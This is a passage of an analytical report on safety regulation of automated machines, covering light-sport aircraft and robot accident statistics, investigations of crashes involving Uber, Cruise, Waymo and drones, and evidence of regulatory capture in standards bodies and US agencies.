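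*Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft Compared with General Aviation Aircraft* (Mills and DeJohn, 2016) reports about 30 accidents per 100,000 hours of personal flying in light-sport aircraft, compared with about 13 in other small aircraft. The fatal accident rate was about twice as high, at roughly 5 compared with 2.6. The gap is too large to ignore, but it cannot be attributed to self-declaration alone. The light-sport figures combine factory-built aircraft with experimental ones, which do not have to meet the same requirements. Light-sport pilots can also qualify with less training and fly without an aviation medical certificate, and very light aeroplanes are harder to land in gusty wind.

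The FAA visited manufacturers and distributors of light-sport aircraft, and its 2010 assessment found that most of those it examined could not fully show that they met the standards, as they had declared. In 2012 the agency said it should reconsider its reliance on manufacturers' statements and become more involved. Investigators also found gaps in the standards themselves after several Zodiac CH 601 XL aeroplanes broke up in flight.

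The FAA nevertheless used the light-sport record to justify expanding the system. Its MOSAIC rule, issued in July 2025, replaced the weight limit with limits based on stalling speed and allowed up to four seats. When it proposed the rule in 2023, the FAA argued that light-sport aircraft had a lower accident rate than amateur-built aeroplanes. This comparison is lenient because amateur builders do not have to meet any design standard. The lower rate suggests that a declared standard may be better than none. It does not show that self-declaration is as safe as the type certification that most factory-built light aircraft have gone through, and Mills and DeJohn's figures suggest it is less safe.

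### Counting deaths caused by robots

Injury records long had no separate code for robots, so researchers have had to search written descriptions instead. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) identify the missing code as an obstacle to measuring how often robots hurt people.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and for combinations such as "lifting arm" and "die cast". He then read each match and kept only the deaths he could confirm involved a robot. He found 41 over 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths and mobile robots in seven. Thirty-two of the 41 deaths were described as involving contact with a robot moving under its own power.

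Only 30 descriptions included the type of robot. Die-casting and injection-moulding robots were involved in six deaths, driverless forklifts and welding robots in four each, and robots working with presses in three. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions included the task for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 cases it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often short, so a worker may be tempted to skip a full shutdown.

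NIOSH (2017), the federal research institute where Layne worked, had earlier announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne's total, in a period two years shorter. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) reports that the 61 deaths came from the same federal census, so a different data source cannot explain the gap.

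The most likely explanation is that Layne applied a stricter test. For example, he rejected cases in which the word "robot" appeared only in a description of the victim's usual job. Searching for the word can return irrelevant cases; OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. The earlier researchers may also have used a broader definition of a robot. But NIOSH did not publish its method with the earlier figure, and Layne does not discuss the difference.

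Layne's figure is probably too low. He did not search for terms such as "manipulator", and the census descriptions were brief until 2011, when the space for them increased. Robots were probably involved in about two US workplace deaths a year, perhaps three.

### Deaths per robot

Layne counted seven robot-related deaths in 1992–1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the next four five-year periods. The counts barely changed, although NIOSH expected deaths to rise as companies installed more robots. The number of robots was growing, so deaths per robot probably fell.

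Robot numbers for two of these periods can be estimated from published robot density figures. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 1.34 industrial robots in 2005 and 1.71 in 2011 for every 1,000 workers employed in 1990. About 119 million Americans had jobs in 1990, which implies roughly 159,000 robots in 2005 and 203,000 in 2011.

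| Period | Deaths | Deaths per year | Robots in use | Deaths per 100,000 robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 1.8 | 159,000 | 1.1 |
| 2008–2012 | 7 | 1.4 | 203,000 | 0.7 |

The rate appears to have fallen by 39%, but with so few deaths the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 77% to a rise of 64%. The estimates of robot numbers are also rough because they apply an average across local areas to the whole country. Some of the deaths were caused by driverless vehicles, which are not counted in the robot totals.

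A comparison over a longer period makes a real decline in deaths per robot more likely. Annual deaths rose by about half between 1992–1997 and 2013–2017. If the number of robots tripled over those two decades, deaths per robot halved. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an eight-fold increase in robots per manufacturing worker over three decades, so tripling is probably a cautious assumption. More deaths may also have been missed in the 1990s than later because the early descriptions were brief, which would make the true decline steeper.

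*Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) cites Layne's count as evidence that traditional robots have a good safety record. That is probably right for people who rarely enter the fenced area. But the number of robots in use is a poor measure of exposure for a maintenance worker, whose danger depends on how often the robot jams and whether somebody has cut its power. Nobody publishes how many hours people spend inside robot cells.

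### Do robots make workplaces safer?

Robots can injure the people who repair them, but they can also prevent injuries by taking over heavy or dangerous work. Gihleb and colleagues examined robots' overall effect on workplace injuries with OSHA data from 2005 to 2011. Employers' decisions to buy robots may depend on how dangerous their factories already are, so the researchers predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe.

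An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was 28%. Robot numbers grew much less than that over the period, which implied a reduction of about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers. Areas with more robots also had fewer people in physically demanding jobs, which is consistent with robots having taken over some of the harmful work. However, the study found no clear effect on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

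In *Does the rise of robotic technology make people healthier?*, Gunadi and Ryu (2021) also found a benefit. A 10% increase in robots per 1,000 workers was associated with a reduction of about 10% in the share of low-skilled people who reported poor health. This is weaker evidence about workplace safety, because health depends on much more than injuries at work.

Using data from 33 states, Ang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in robot exposure reduced non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but raised the rate of fatal ones by 1.3%. This implies about 33,000 fewer non-fatal injuries and 42 more deaths a year from 1996 to 2010. Layne found fewer than two robot-related deaths a year in roughly the same period. Even if he missed most of them, robots striking people could not account for the 42 additional deaths. Automation may have pushed some workers into more dangerous jobs, or the estimate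 may reflect other differences between states. It is a reason to study deaths more closely, but it provides little evidence about whether robot standards work.

Warehouse robots have had mixed effects too. In 2020 the news organization Reveal analysed internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses and found that serious injuries were over 50% more common in those with robots. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found that robots in Amazon's warehouses reduced severe injuries by about 40% but increased less severe ones by about 77%. The findings may differ partly because Reveal counted injuries as serious even if they only restricted a worker's duties.

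The pace of work is a likely cause of the extra injuries. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers walk less and pick more items. Reveal reported that targets rose from about 100 items an hour to 300 or more. A robot standard can limit how fast a machine approaches a person or how hard it hits them, but it does not limit how many times an hour the person must reach for a shelf.

### Standards, fences and other explanations

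The most direct evidence for robot standards comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 injury claims from 2,399 possible matches, with three people reviewing each one. Claims fell by 51% over the period, and those that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that these declines are "perhaps" evidence that new safety standards worked.

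The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The recorded injury rate for all US private employers fell by about 53% in the same period, from 5.7 to 2.7 per 100 workers. Ohio also lost about a third of its factory jobs. But companies were probably using more robots by 2020, so claims per robot may have fallen by much more than half. The study fitted a trend to the whole period and did not test for a change after each new standard. It also excludes large companies that insure themselves, which may include many of the biggest users of robots.

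About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a better fence would not have prevented most of these. Claims in service industries did not fall. Nearly three-quarters of them came from temporary staffing agencies, whose injured workers were mostly in factories, so the factory total understates factory injuries. A standard may do little for a temporary worker who has not received the training it calls for.

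Fencing probably prevented many injuries, but the credit belongs partly to OSHA's guarding rule and not only to R15.06. According to Hearl and colleagues, a robot accident requires both a person in the danger zone and an unexpected movement. Fences and interlocked gates keep people out, and cutting the power prevents the movement. They cite a 1987 analysis of 32 incidents in which 23 of the victims were production-line workers and only six were maintenance workers. In Layne's later data, most deaths occurred during maintenance. This difference would be expected if fences had kept production workers out while repairers still had to go in, although the 1987 analysis included non-fatal injuries and both samples are small.

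OSHA's binding rules on guarding and lockout were already in force when Layne's data begin, so the data cannot show how deaths changed when those rules took effect. They can also show little about the revised robot standards of 1999 and 2012, because with about nine deaths in each five-year period, a drop to four could still be due to chance.

Employers also have financial reasons to prevent injuries, whatever a standard recommends. Injured US workers usually claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer, and a larger employer's premiums tend to rise after expensive claims. In Ohio, claims by six workers with permanent total disabilities cost about $4 million, almost half the total for all 1,076 claims. The risk of such a claim may be enough to make a company install a safety fence.

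The 2012 revision of R15.06 offers a way to separate the standard's effect on injuries from the effects of OSHA's rules and insurance costs. It applied mainly to new installations, so many factories had robots built to the old and new editions side by side, with the same employer, insurer and OSHA rules. If the newer robots injured fewer people per hour of maintenance, after adjusting for age and task, the difference would more likely be due to the standard than to OSHA's rules or insurance costs. Employers and insurers have some of the records needed for this comparison, but nobody appears to have published one.

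## What accident investigations found

Crash and injury rates show how often machines hurt people, but not why, or whether a different rule would have helped. Investigators can examine those questions one accident at a time. The NTSB, the main US investigator of transport accidents, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or order a change.

Investigators study accidents that happened, so their reports don't show how often accidents occur and leave out those that a rule prevented. Hindsight is also a problem, because most companies would look careless under this much scrutiny after a death, and nobody examines a similar company that had no accident. Case reports are more useful for showing which rules existed, whether people followed them, and what might have prevented a particular accident.

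### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

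| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
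| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it erased the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered such pedestrians.

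The Uber car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had restricted emergency braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms. The software waited one second after detecting an emergency. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard, even to soften the impact.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during tests because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the Volvo system either avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

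That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber's safety management. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in the field. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone ban in the eleven months to February 2018. These violations gave Uber good reason to know that a ban was not enough, but after dismissing nine of the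 operators and retraining the other nine, it kept sending operators out alone.

### Would other rules have prevented the Tempe crash?

Uber broke no federal vehicle standard, because none required automatic braking or covered automated driving systems. Arizona had no application process for testing, and a company with an operator in the car did not have to file a safety plan. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Both Uber's policy and Arizona law already forbade what the operator was doing, so another prohibition would have added little, but nobody outside Uber was checking how the company enforced its policy.

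Voluntary documents already covered this weakness. SAE's J3018, published in 2015, gave guidance on training and overseeing test operators. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA encouraged companies to consider monitoring whether drivers were paying attention. Uber published a safety self-assessment only in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

California's permit required operator training and active monitoring of the car, but not a second operator, so the state might have approved the same arrangement. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the Tempe crash strongly influenced, is more specific. A company testing above 25 mph must use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training, and must explain how it will prevent inattention. Applying was voluntary, yet by late 2019 all six developers testing in the state had applied, and officials had asked each for more information. A reviewer who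 had asked Uber in 2017 how often it watched its recordings would have found the problem.

A binding standard for automatic emergency braking might have done more. Federal law generally prohibits manufacturers and repair businesses from disabling equipment that a standard requires, so Uber might have had to solve the radar problem before testing. Uber solved it within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency. It also brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away.

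The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies testing an ADS on public roads, and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to grading software, but it doesn't justify failing to ask whether a company has a safety manager or supervises its operators, which mattered more in Tempe.

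The NTSB (2021) rated the response unacceptable and gave an example of why evaluating companies' statements matters as much as requiring them. The operator of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas had told NHTSA that its attendants would be able to take control, but when the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the attendant could not easily reach the controls.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the Cruise car's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software also did not detect her under the car. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, but she survived.

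Cruise left the dragging out of its accounts to regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a videoconference with NHTSA the morning after the crash. Cruise's employees did not mention the dragging, and their video failed to play during the part that showed it. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted it. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the report, even in a follow-up ten days after the crash.

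The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services as passenger carriers, had a similar experience. In a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), a commission staff member recalled that a Cruise manager had said by phone that the car stopped immediately and had not disclosed that it then moved again. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received it two weeks later.

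Whether Cruise meant to deceive depends partly on which statements are at issue. According to Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the episode for the company, interviewed 88 people and did not establish any intent to mislead officials in the oral briefings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were briefing regulators. In the later criminal case over the written report, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation.

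NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's safety around pedestrians in October, but California's DMV was the first to take the driverless cars off the road, suspending Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the department's power to act immediately against an unreasonable risk, and lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

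The fines came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Besides the $1.5 million it agreed to pay NHTSA, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It first offered the CPUC $75,000 but ended up paying the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024). Losing the permits was much more serious because Cruise could no longer run its driverless business in California.

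Cruise broke a binding rule on reporting, but no specific federal standard governed what its car should do after hitting someone. NHTSA's voluntary guidance did include behaviour after a crash among its 12 elements. A competency test would probably not have included a pedestrian thrown under the car by another driver, which supports the argument that fixed tests miss unanticipated dangers. A more general rule could have required a driverless car to stay where it was after any serious collision until a person had checked around and under it. That would probably have kept Cruise's car from dragging the pedestrian, though stopped cars would block some traffic.

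### Waymo's school buses, construction zones and emergency scenes

Waymo's cars broke a Texas traffic law that requires every driver to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. By early December 2025, Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, a student had crossed in front of the car moments before one of these passes.

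NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a similar incident in Georgia. Waymo updated the software in all its vehicles by 17 November, but the district reported another violation on 1 December. Four days later the company announced a recall but refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. None needed a garage visit, and Waymo had installed the update before filing. The filing still put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

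The remedy was incomplete. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software update may do little about such mistakes unless it prevents assistants from releasing a car while a stop arm is out.

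Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and none of the incidents the NTSB set out to investigate involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company may be right, as five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. But a list of violations doesn't show how often Waymo's cars commit them compared with human drivers.

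In 2026, Waymo suspended freeway service and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. That July, NHTSA's head told developers to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, who do not bring extra people to move a stranded robotaxi. Claims Journal reports that he planned to meet with the companies about it, so NHTSA began with what responsive regulation calls persuasion.

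None of these changes required a prior ADS standard. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a safety defect even if they meet every federal standard. In the school bus case, Waymo changed its software within a month of NHTSA opening its investigation, much faster than any rulemaking. However, the cars had already endangered children by then, and a recall deals only with the failure that prompted it. School buses, roadworks and fire engines are predictable parts of city driving, so NHTSA could have tested for them before launch far more easily than for the Cruise crash.

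### A firefighting plane and two delivery drones

On 9 January 2025 a hobbyist's drone hit a firefighting plane working on the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days during the emergency. Federal prosecutors said the hobbyist had launched the drone from a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flown it more than a mile and lost sight of it.

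The FAA had temporarily banned drones around the fires, and hobbyists must normally keep their drones in sight, so clear binding rules already prohibited the flight. The pilot pleaded guilty and agreed to pay restitution. His lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. DJI removed its voluntary no-fly limits in the United States four days after the collision. A rule requiring drones to load temporary flight bans and automatically stay out of the restricted areas might have prevented the collision.

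In the second accident, which happened under closer federal supervision, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at an Oregon test site in December 2024. Bloomberg later reported, from NTSB records, that faulty readings from their laser sensors had made the software register a landing and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. A software update had made the sensors more vulnerable to rain. The drones also lacked the switches that Amazon's previous model used to confirm contact with the ground.

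The FAA had approved the new model for deliveries that autumn. That approval offered little protection against a fault that a later update introduced. The same problem could arise under the proposed Part 108 if a maker were allowed to declare that its drone meets a standard and then change the software without repeating the relevant tests.

### Two deaths beside robots

In July 1984 a robot killed a worker at an American die-casting company with about 280 employees. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) describe NIOSH's investigation in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. An experienced operator entered the robot's working area while it was running, probably to clear scrap metal with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post and kept pressing on his chest. He died five days later.

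The company had installed safety rails but left gaps of 19 and 32 inches. The post was meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The operator had finished the robot manufacturer's training course, which warned against entering the area, three weeks earlier. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that his behaviour may have been the major factor. The layout seems at least as important, because it let him walk in through a gap and be crushed against the post.

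General machine-guarding rules existed, but the American robot standard was still a draft. The draft already stated that railings only warn people and that a more dangerous robot may need a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate. A finished standard would have given this small company, which had bought its robot used, a better design to copy. After the death, the company put up a fence that covered the gaps.

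In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a warehouse worker in Washington State. Schoonover and colleagues report that it had stopped because its sensors detected an object, probably a piece of plastic caught on the forks. The worker apparently reached under the raised forks to remove it without pressing the emergency stop. Once the object was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work and the forks came down on him.

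The manufacturer's instructions called for using the emergency stop, and OSHA's lockout rule also addresses the danger of unexpected startup. State investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. A forklift that stayed still until somebody deliberately restarted it would be safer, because preventing an accident would not depend on a hurried worker remembering a procedure.

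### Causes, breaches and remedies

In most of these cases somebody broke an existing law or instruction, so another prohibition would probably have changed little. The more promising measures, such as active emergency braking in Tempe or a complete fence around the die-casting robot, would have worked despite the mistake.

| Case | Main cause | Rule or standard at the time | Breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
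| Uber, 2018 | Distracted operator; poor safety management; weak software | Arizona traffic law; voluntary SAE and NHTSA guidance | Operator broke state law and company policy | State suspended testing; Uber restored second operator and Volvo's braking |
| Cruise, 2023 | Car moved with a pedestrian underneath | Federal crash reporting order; California permits | False and incomplete reporting | Permit suspension, recall and fines |
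| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Software failures; a remote assistant's error | Texas traffic law; federal defect law | Illegal passes | Software update and recall; NTSB investigation |
| Firefighting plane, 2025 | Drone flown out of sight | Temporary flight ban; line-of-sight rule | Both | Criminal conviction and restitution |
| Amazon drones, 2024 | False landing signal after an update | FAA approval of the drone | None established | Changes to the altitude-sensing system |
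| Die-casting robot, 1984 | Gaps in guarding; crushing point | General guarding rules; draft robot standard | Operator ignored training | Full fence |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Automatic restart | Manufacturer's instructions; lockout rule | Emergency stop not used | Recommended procedures, training and checks |

Permit suspension was the strongest remedy because it stopped the activity before anyone had agreed on a fix. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash and could decide when its driverless cars returned, while Waymo kept operating in Austin as it revised its software. A state can also act quickly without an application process. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after its crash, but the order applied only to Uber. When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

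## Evidence of regulatory capture

The governor behind Arizona's light oversight of self-driving tests had a close relationship with Uber before the Tempe crash. This raises the possibility of regulatory capture but does not prove it. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of industry access, a resulting shift in a rule or its enforcement toward the industry, and a loss to the public, such as less safety or fewer suppliers. Access alone is weak evidence, because regulators need to consult brake manufacturers to write a good braking test.

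The same test applies to standards committees and agencies, but agencies are easier to investigate. Public-records laws let journalists read a governor's email, while a committee's drafts and ballots are usually private. A shortage of scandals at standards bodies is therefore weak evidence that they are free of capture.

### Who writes the standards

SAE International, in *Return on Investment* (2024), says more than 5,000 companies take part in its standards work. GAMA, a trade group for aircraft makers, gives the fees and voting rules at ASTM and SAE in two guides, *ASTM International* and *SAE International & ARINC IA*. The American robot standard, R15.06, belongs to the Association for Advancing Automation, or A3 (2025), which calls itself "the leading global advocate for the benefits of automating".

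| Body | Who takes part | Votes | Fee to take part | Price of a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Engineers from industry, government and research | One per person | None | About $90 |
| ASTM F38 (drones) | Makers, federal agencies, trade associations, academics and others | One per company | $75 a year | About $40–80 |
| ISO/TC 299 (robots) | National standards bodies | One per country | Varies by country | Varies |
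| A3 (R15.06) | Robot makers, users and other experts | Balanced by interest group | Not published with the standard | From $655 |

SAE's rule allows a company to have several votes if several of its employees sit on a committee, although those employees are supposed to act as individual engineers. ASTM's rule prevents this, but twenty drone makers with a shared interest would still have twenty votes. ASTM reports that its drone committee, F38, has over 130 members and that about 50 of them attend its twice-yearly meetings.

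The American National Standards Institute, which accredits A3's process, expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. Rocking Robots reports that a Honda safety consultant chairs the R15.06 drafting group and a manager from the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman is vice chair. Honda uses robots and Yaskawa sells them, so the two may disagree about who should pay for a safeguard. But a committee of makers, integrators and employers could meet the one-third limit without including anyone accountable to workers.

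Taking part in standards work mainly requires time. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, recorded how many of its committee members attended the 2024 meetings of ISO's working group on industrial robot safety. Three joined one online meeting and two joined another. The three in-person meetings covered 21 calendar days. Nobody went to the one in the US, two people went to the one in Britain and one went to the one in Canada. A robot maker can treat the travel as product development, but a union or a small charity would have to find the money elsewhere.

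No study appears to have measured whether committees with more outsiders write stricter safety standards. The closest evidence is a 2012 study by the economist Timothy Simcoe, which found that the body that sets internet standards took longer to agree as commercial interests became more important. Industry committees do not always write as little as possible. The two parts of ISO 10218, the robot standard, grew from 122 pages to 318 in the 2025 revision, although length is a poor measure of strictness. A better measure would be how many of the committee members' existing products failed the new standard when it came out.

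The price of R15.06 matters because OSHA tells its inspectors to use the standard. A workshop with one robot, or a worker checking whether a fence is adequate, must pay at least $655 to read it. Standards bodies say such prices fund their work, and Marchant notes that they copyright the texts. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post standards online for free when the law had incorporated them. The ruling probably does not cover R15.06, because OSHA has never adopted it as a regulation.

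Industry clearly has access to these committees, but there is little direct evidence that it has weakened their standards at the public's expense. After several Zodiac aeroplanes broke up, investigators found gaps in the light-sport aircraft standards. The gaps show that the public was harmed, but not that manufacturers caused the gaps in order to save money.

### Uber and the governor of Arizona

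In 2018 Arizona released emails between Uber and the staff of Governor Doug Ducey. CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor* describes how his aides set up meetings for the company, directed its executives to city officials during a dispute over airport access, and had the governor's office tweet a message Uber had suggested. Uber also invited a senior aide to work from its San Francisco offices, but he did not accept.

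In August 2016 an Uber executive told Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's deputy chief of staff that tests of self-driving functions would begin that weekend, and asked for "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police to notify. The Guardian concluded that the company and the governor had cooperated on secret tests. 12 News, a Phoenix television station that obtained the emails through its own records request, disputes that the tests were secret. Ducey had publicly welcomed self-driving cars a year earlier, and Waymo was already testing in the state.

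The cars' performance was much less public. Arizona required no reports on it, and the governor's oversight committee met only once. 12 News cites a New York Times report that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between driver interventions. Such figures are a poor way to rank companies, but a regulator who saw this one would have had good reason to ask how Uber supervised its drivers.

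The emails show that Uber had access to Ducey's staff, and the Tempe crash shows how weak oversight could harm the public, but neither shows that Uber caused the policy. Ducey favoured light regulation as a way to attract employers, and his order also applied to Uber's rivals. He might have issued the same order if Uber had never written to his staff.

Ducey also suspended Uber's testing after the crash. *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018) calls this notable for an advocate of self-driving cars. The suspension is fairly weak evidence of independence, because Uber had already stopped testing and there was video of the crash. But it meant that Ducey, rather than Uber, would decide when the tests could resume.

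### General Motors' bills

General Motors tried to gain an advantage through state law. Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles* describes a 2016 Michigan bill, drafted with GM's input, that would have allowed only vehicle manufacturers to operate fleets without driving controls. Legislators revised the language after hearing from Uber and Waymo. Stanford CIS (2017), a law school research centre, called the resulting set of laws "a collective mess".

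Bills without the compromise then appeared in other states. *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017) reports that legislators in four states said GM lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such bills. A GM lobbyist denied that the company was behind the bills. Five sponsors in Illinois and Tennessee had received a total of $13,000 from GM, and the two who commented on the money denied that it had influenced them. Jobs may have mattered more than the money, since a Maryland senator said he had introduced his bill partly because he hoped GM would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore.

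GM argued that one unsafe newcomer could turn the public against all self-driving cars. That danger is real, but experience building cars is a poor measure of whether a company can automate them. The original wording would have excluded Waymo, which now has the best-documented safety record, and admitted GM, whose subsidiary Cruise later lost its California permits.

Most of the campaign failed. Only Michigan had enacted a version of the bill by April 2017, when WilmerHale (2017), a law firm that called the bills protectionist, counted versions in six other states. Lowy reports that some lawmakers refused to introduce the bill because they considered it anti-competitive. At a meeting with the Arizona governor's staff, every other company opposed it.

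Rival companies provide much less protection against regulatory capture when the whole industry wants the same thing. Carmakers and technology companies jointly urged Congress in 2017 to override state rules, according to Carrier Management (2017). They had also opposed an Obama administration proposal that raised the possibility of requiring federal approval before a self-driving system went into service. Congress did not pass the override, but NHTSA still has no power to require that approval.

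By 2022 the industry was also lobbying to reduce crash reporting, as The Star's *Autonomous car developers lobby to defang US safety data regulations* (2022) describes. NHTSA narrowed its reporting order in 2025. This is weak evidence of capture, because the public lost little from the changes except reports on Level 2 tow-away crashes.

### Staff cuts and the revolving door at NHTSA

In February 2025, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, eliminated jobs at NHTSA while the agency was investigating Tesla, which Musk runs. Fortune (2025) notes that Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls.

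Laing (2025), in *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*, reports that NHTSA initially cut 4% of its staff. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* puts departures higher, at 70 to 80 people or about 10%, because it includes buyouts. Three of the seven people overseeing autonomous vehicle safety lost their jobs, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025). This is consistent with a later statement on the Senate Commerce Committee website by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat and critic of the cuts, that NHTSA's automation office had at one point been down to four people.

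NHTSA said it had kept the positions critical to safety. Just Auto adds that the agency had grown by 30% under President Biden and was still much larger than before that growth. By January 2026, however, its workforce had fallen about 30% from its 2024 peak, leaving it smaller than before it grew.

Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but there is little sign that NHTSA treated Tesla leniently, as a captured agency would. It later audited Tesla's crash reports and opened an inquiry into the Cybercab. The staff cuts may even have hurt the company. A dismissed employee quoted in Xataka On's *Elon Musk Fired Self-Drive Car Safety Experts* said it would be ironic if the cuts slowed Tesla down, since companies need NHTSA's specialists to write rules and process exemptions. The greater danger is that an agency with few experts has to rely on what companies tell it.

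Former regulators also take jobs in the industry. David Strickland, who led NHTSA until 2014, became the spokesman for a coalition of self-driving companies in 2016. Mark Rosekind, who led it until January 2017, joined Zoox later that year. Their moves do not show that either man favoured the industry while in office, and Zoox's passengers may benefit from Rosekind's experience. An older case involving Toyota is more troubling because Bloomberg reported in 2010, from court and government records, that former NHTSA employees working for the company had helped to end at least four investigations into unintended acceleration.

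### Who commented on Part 108

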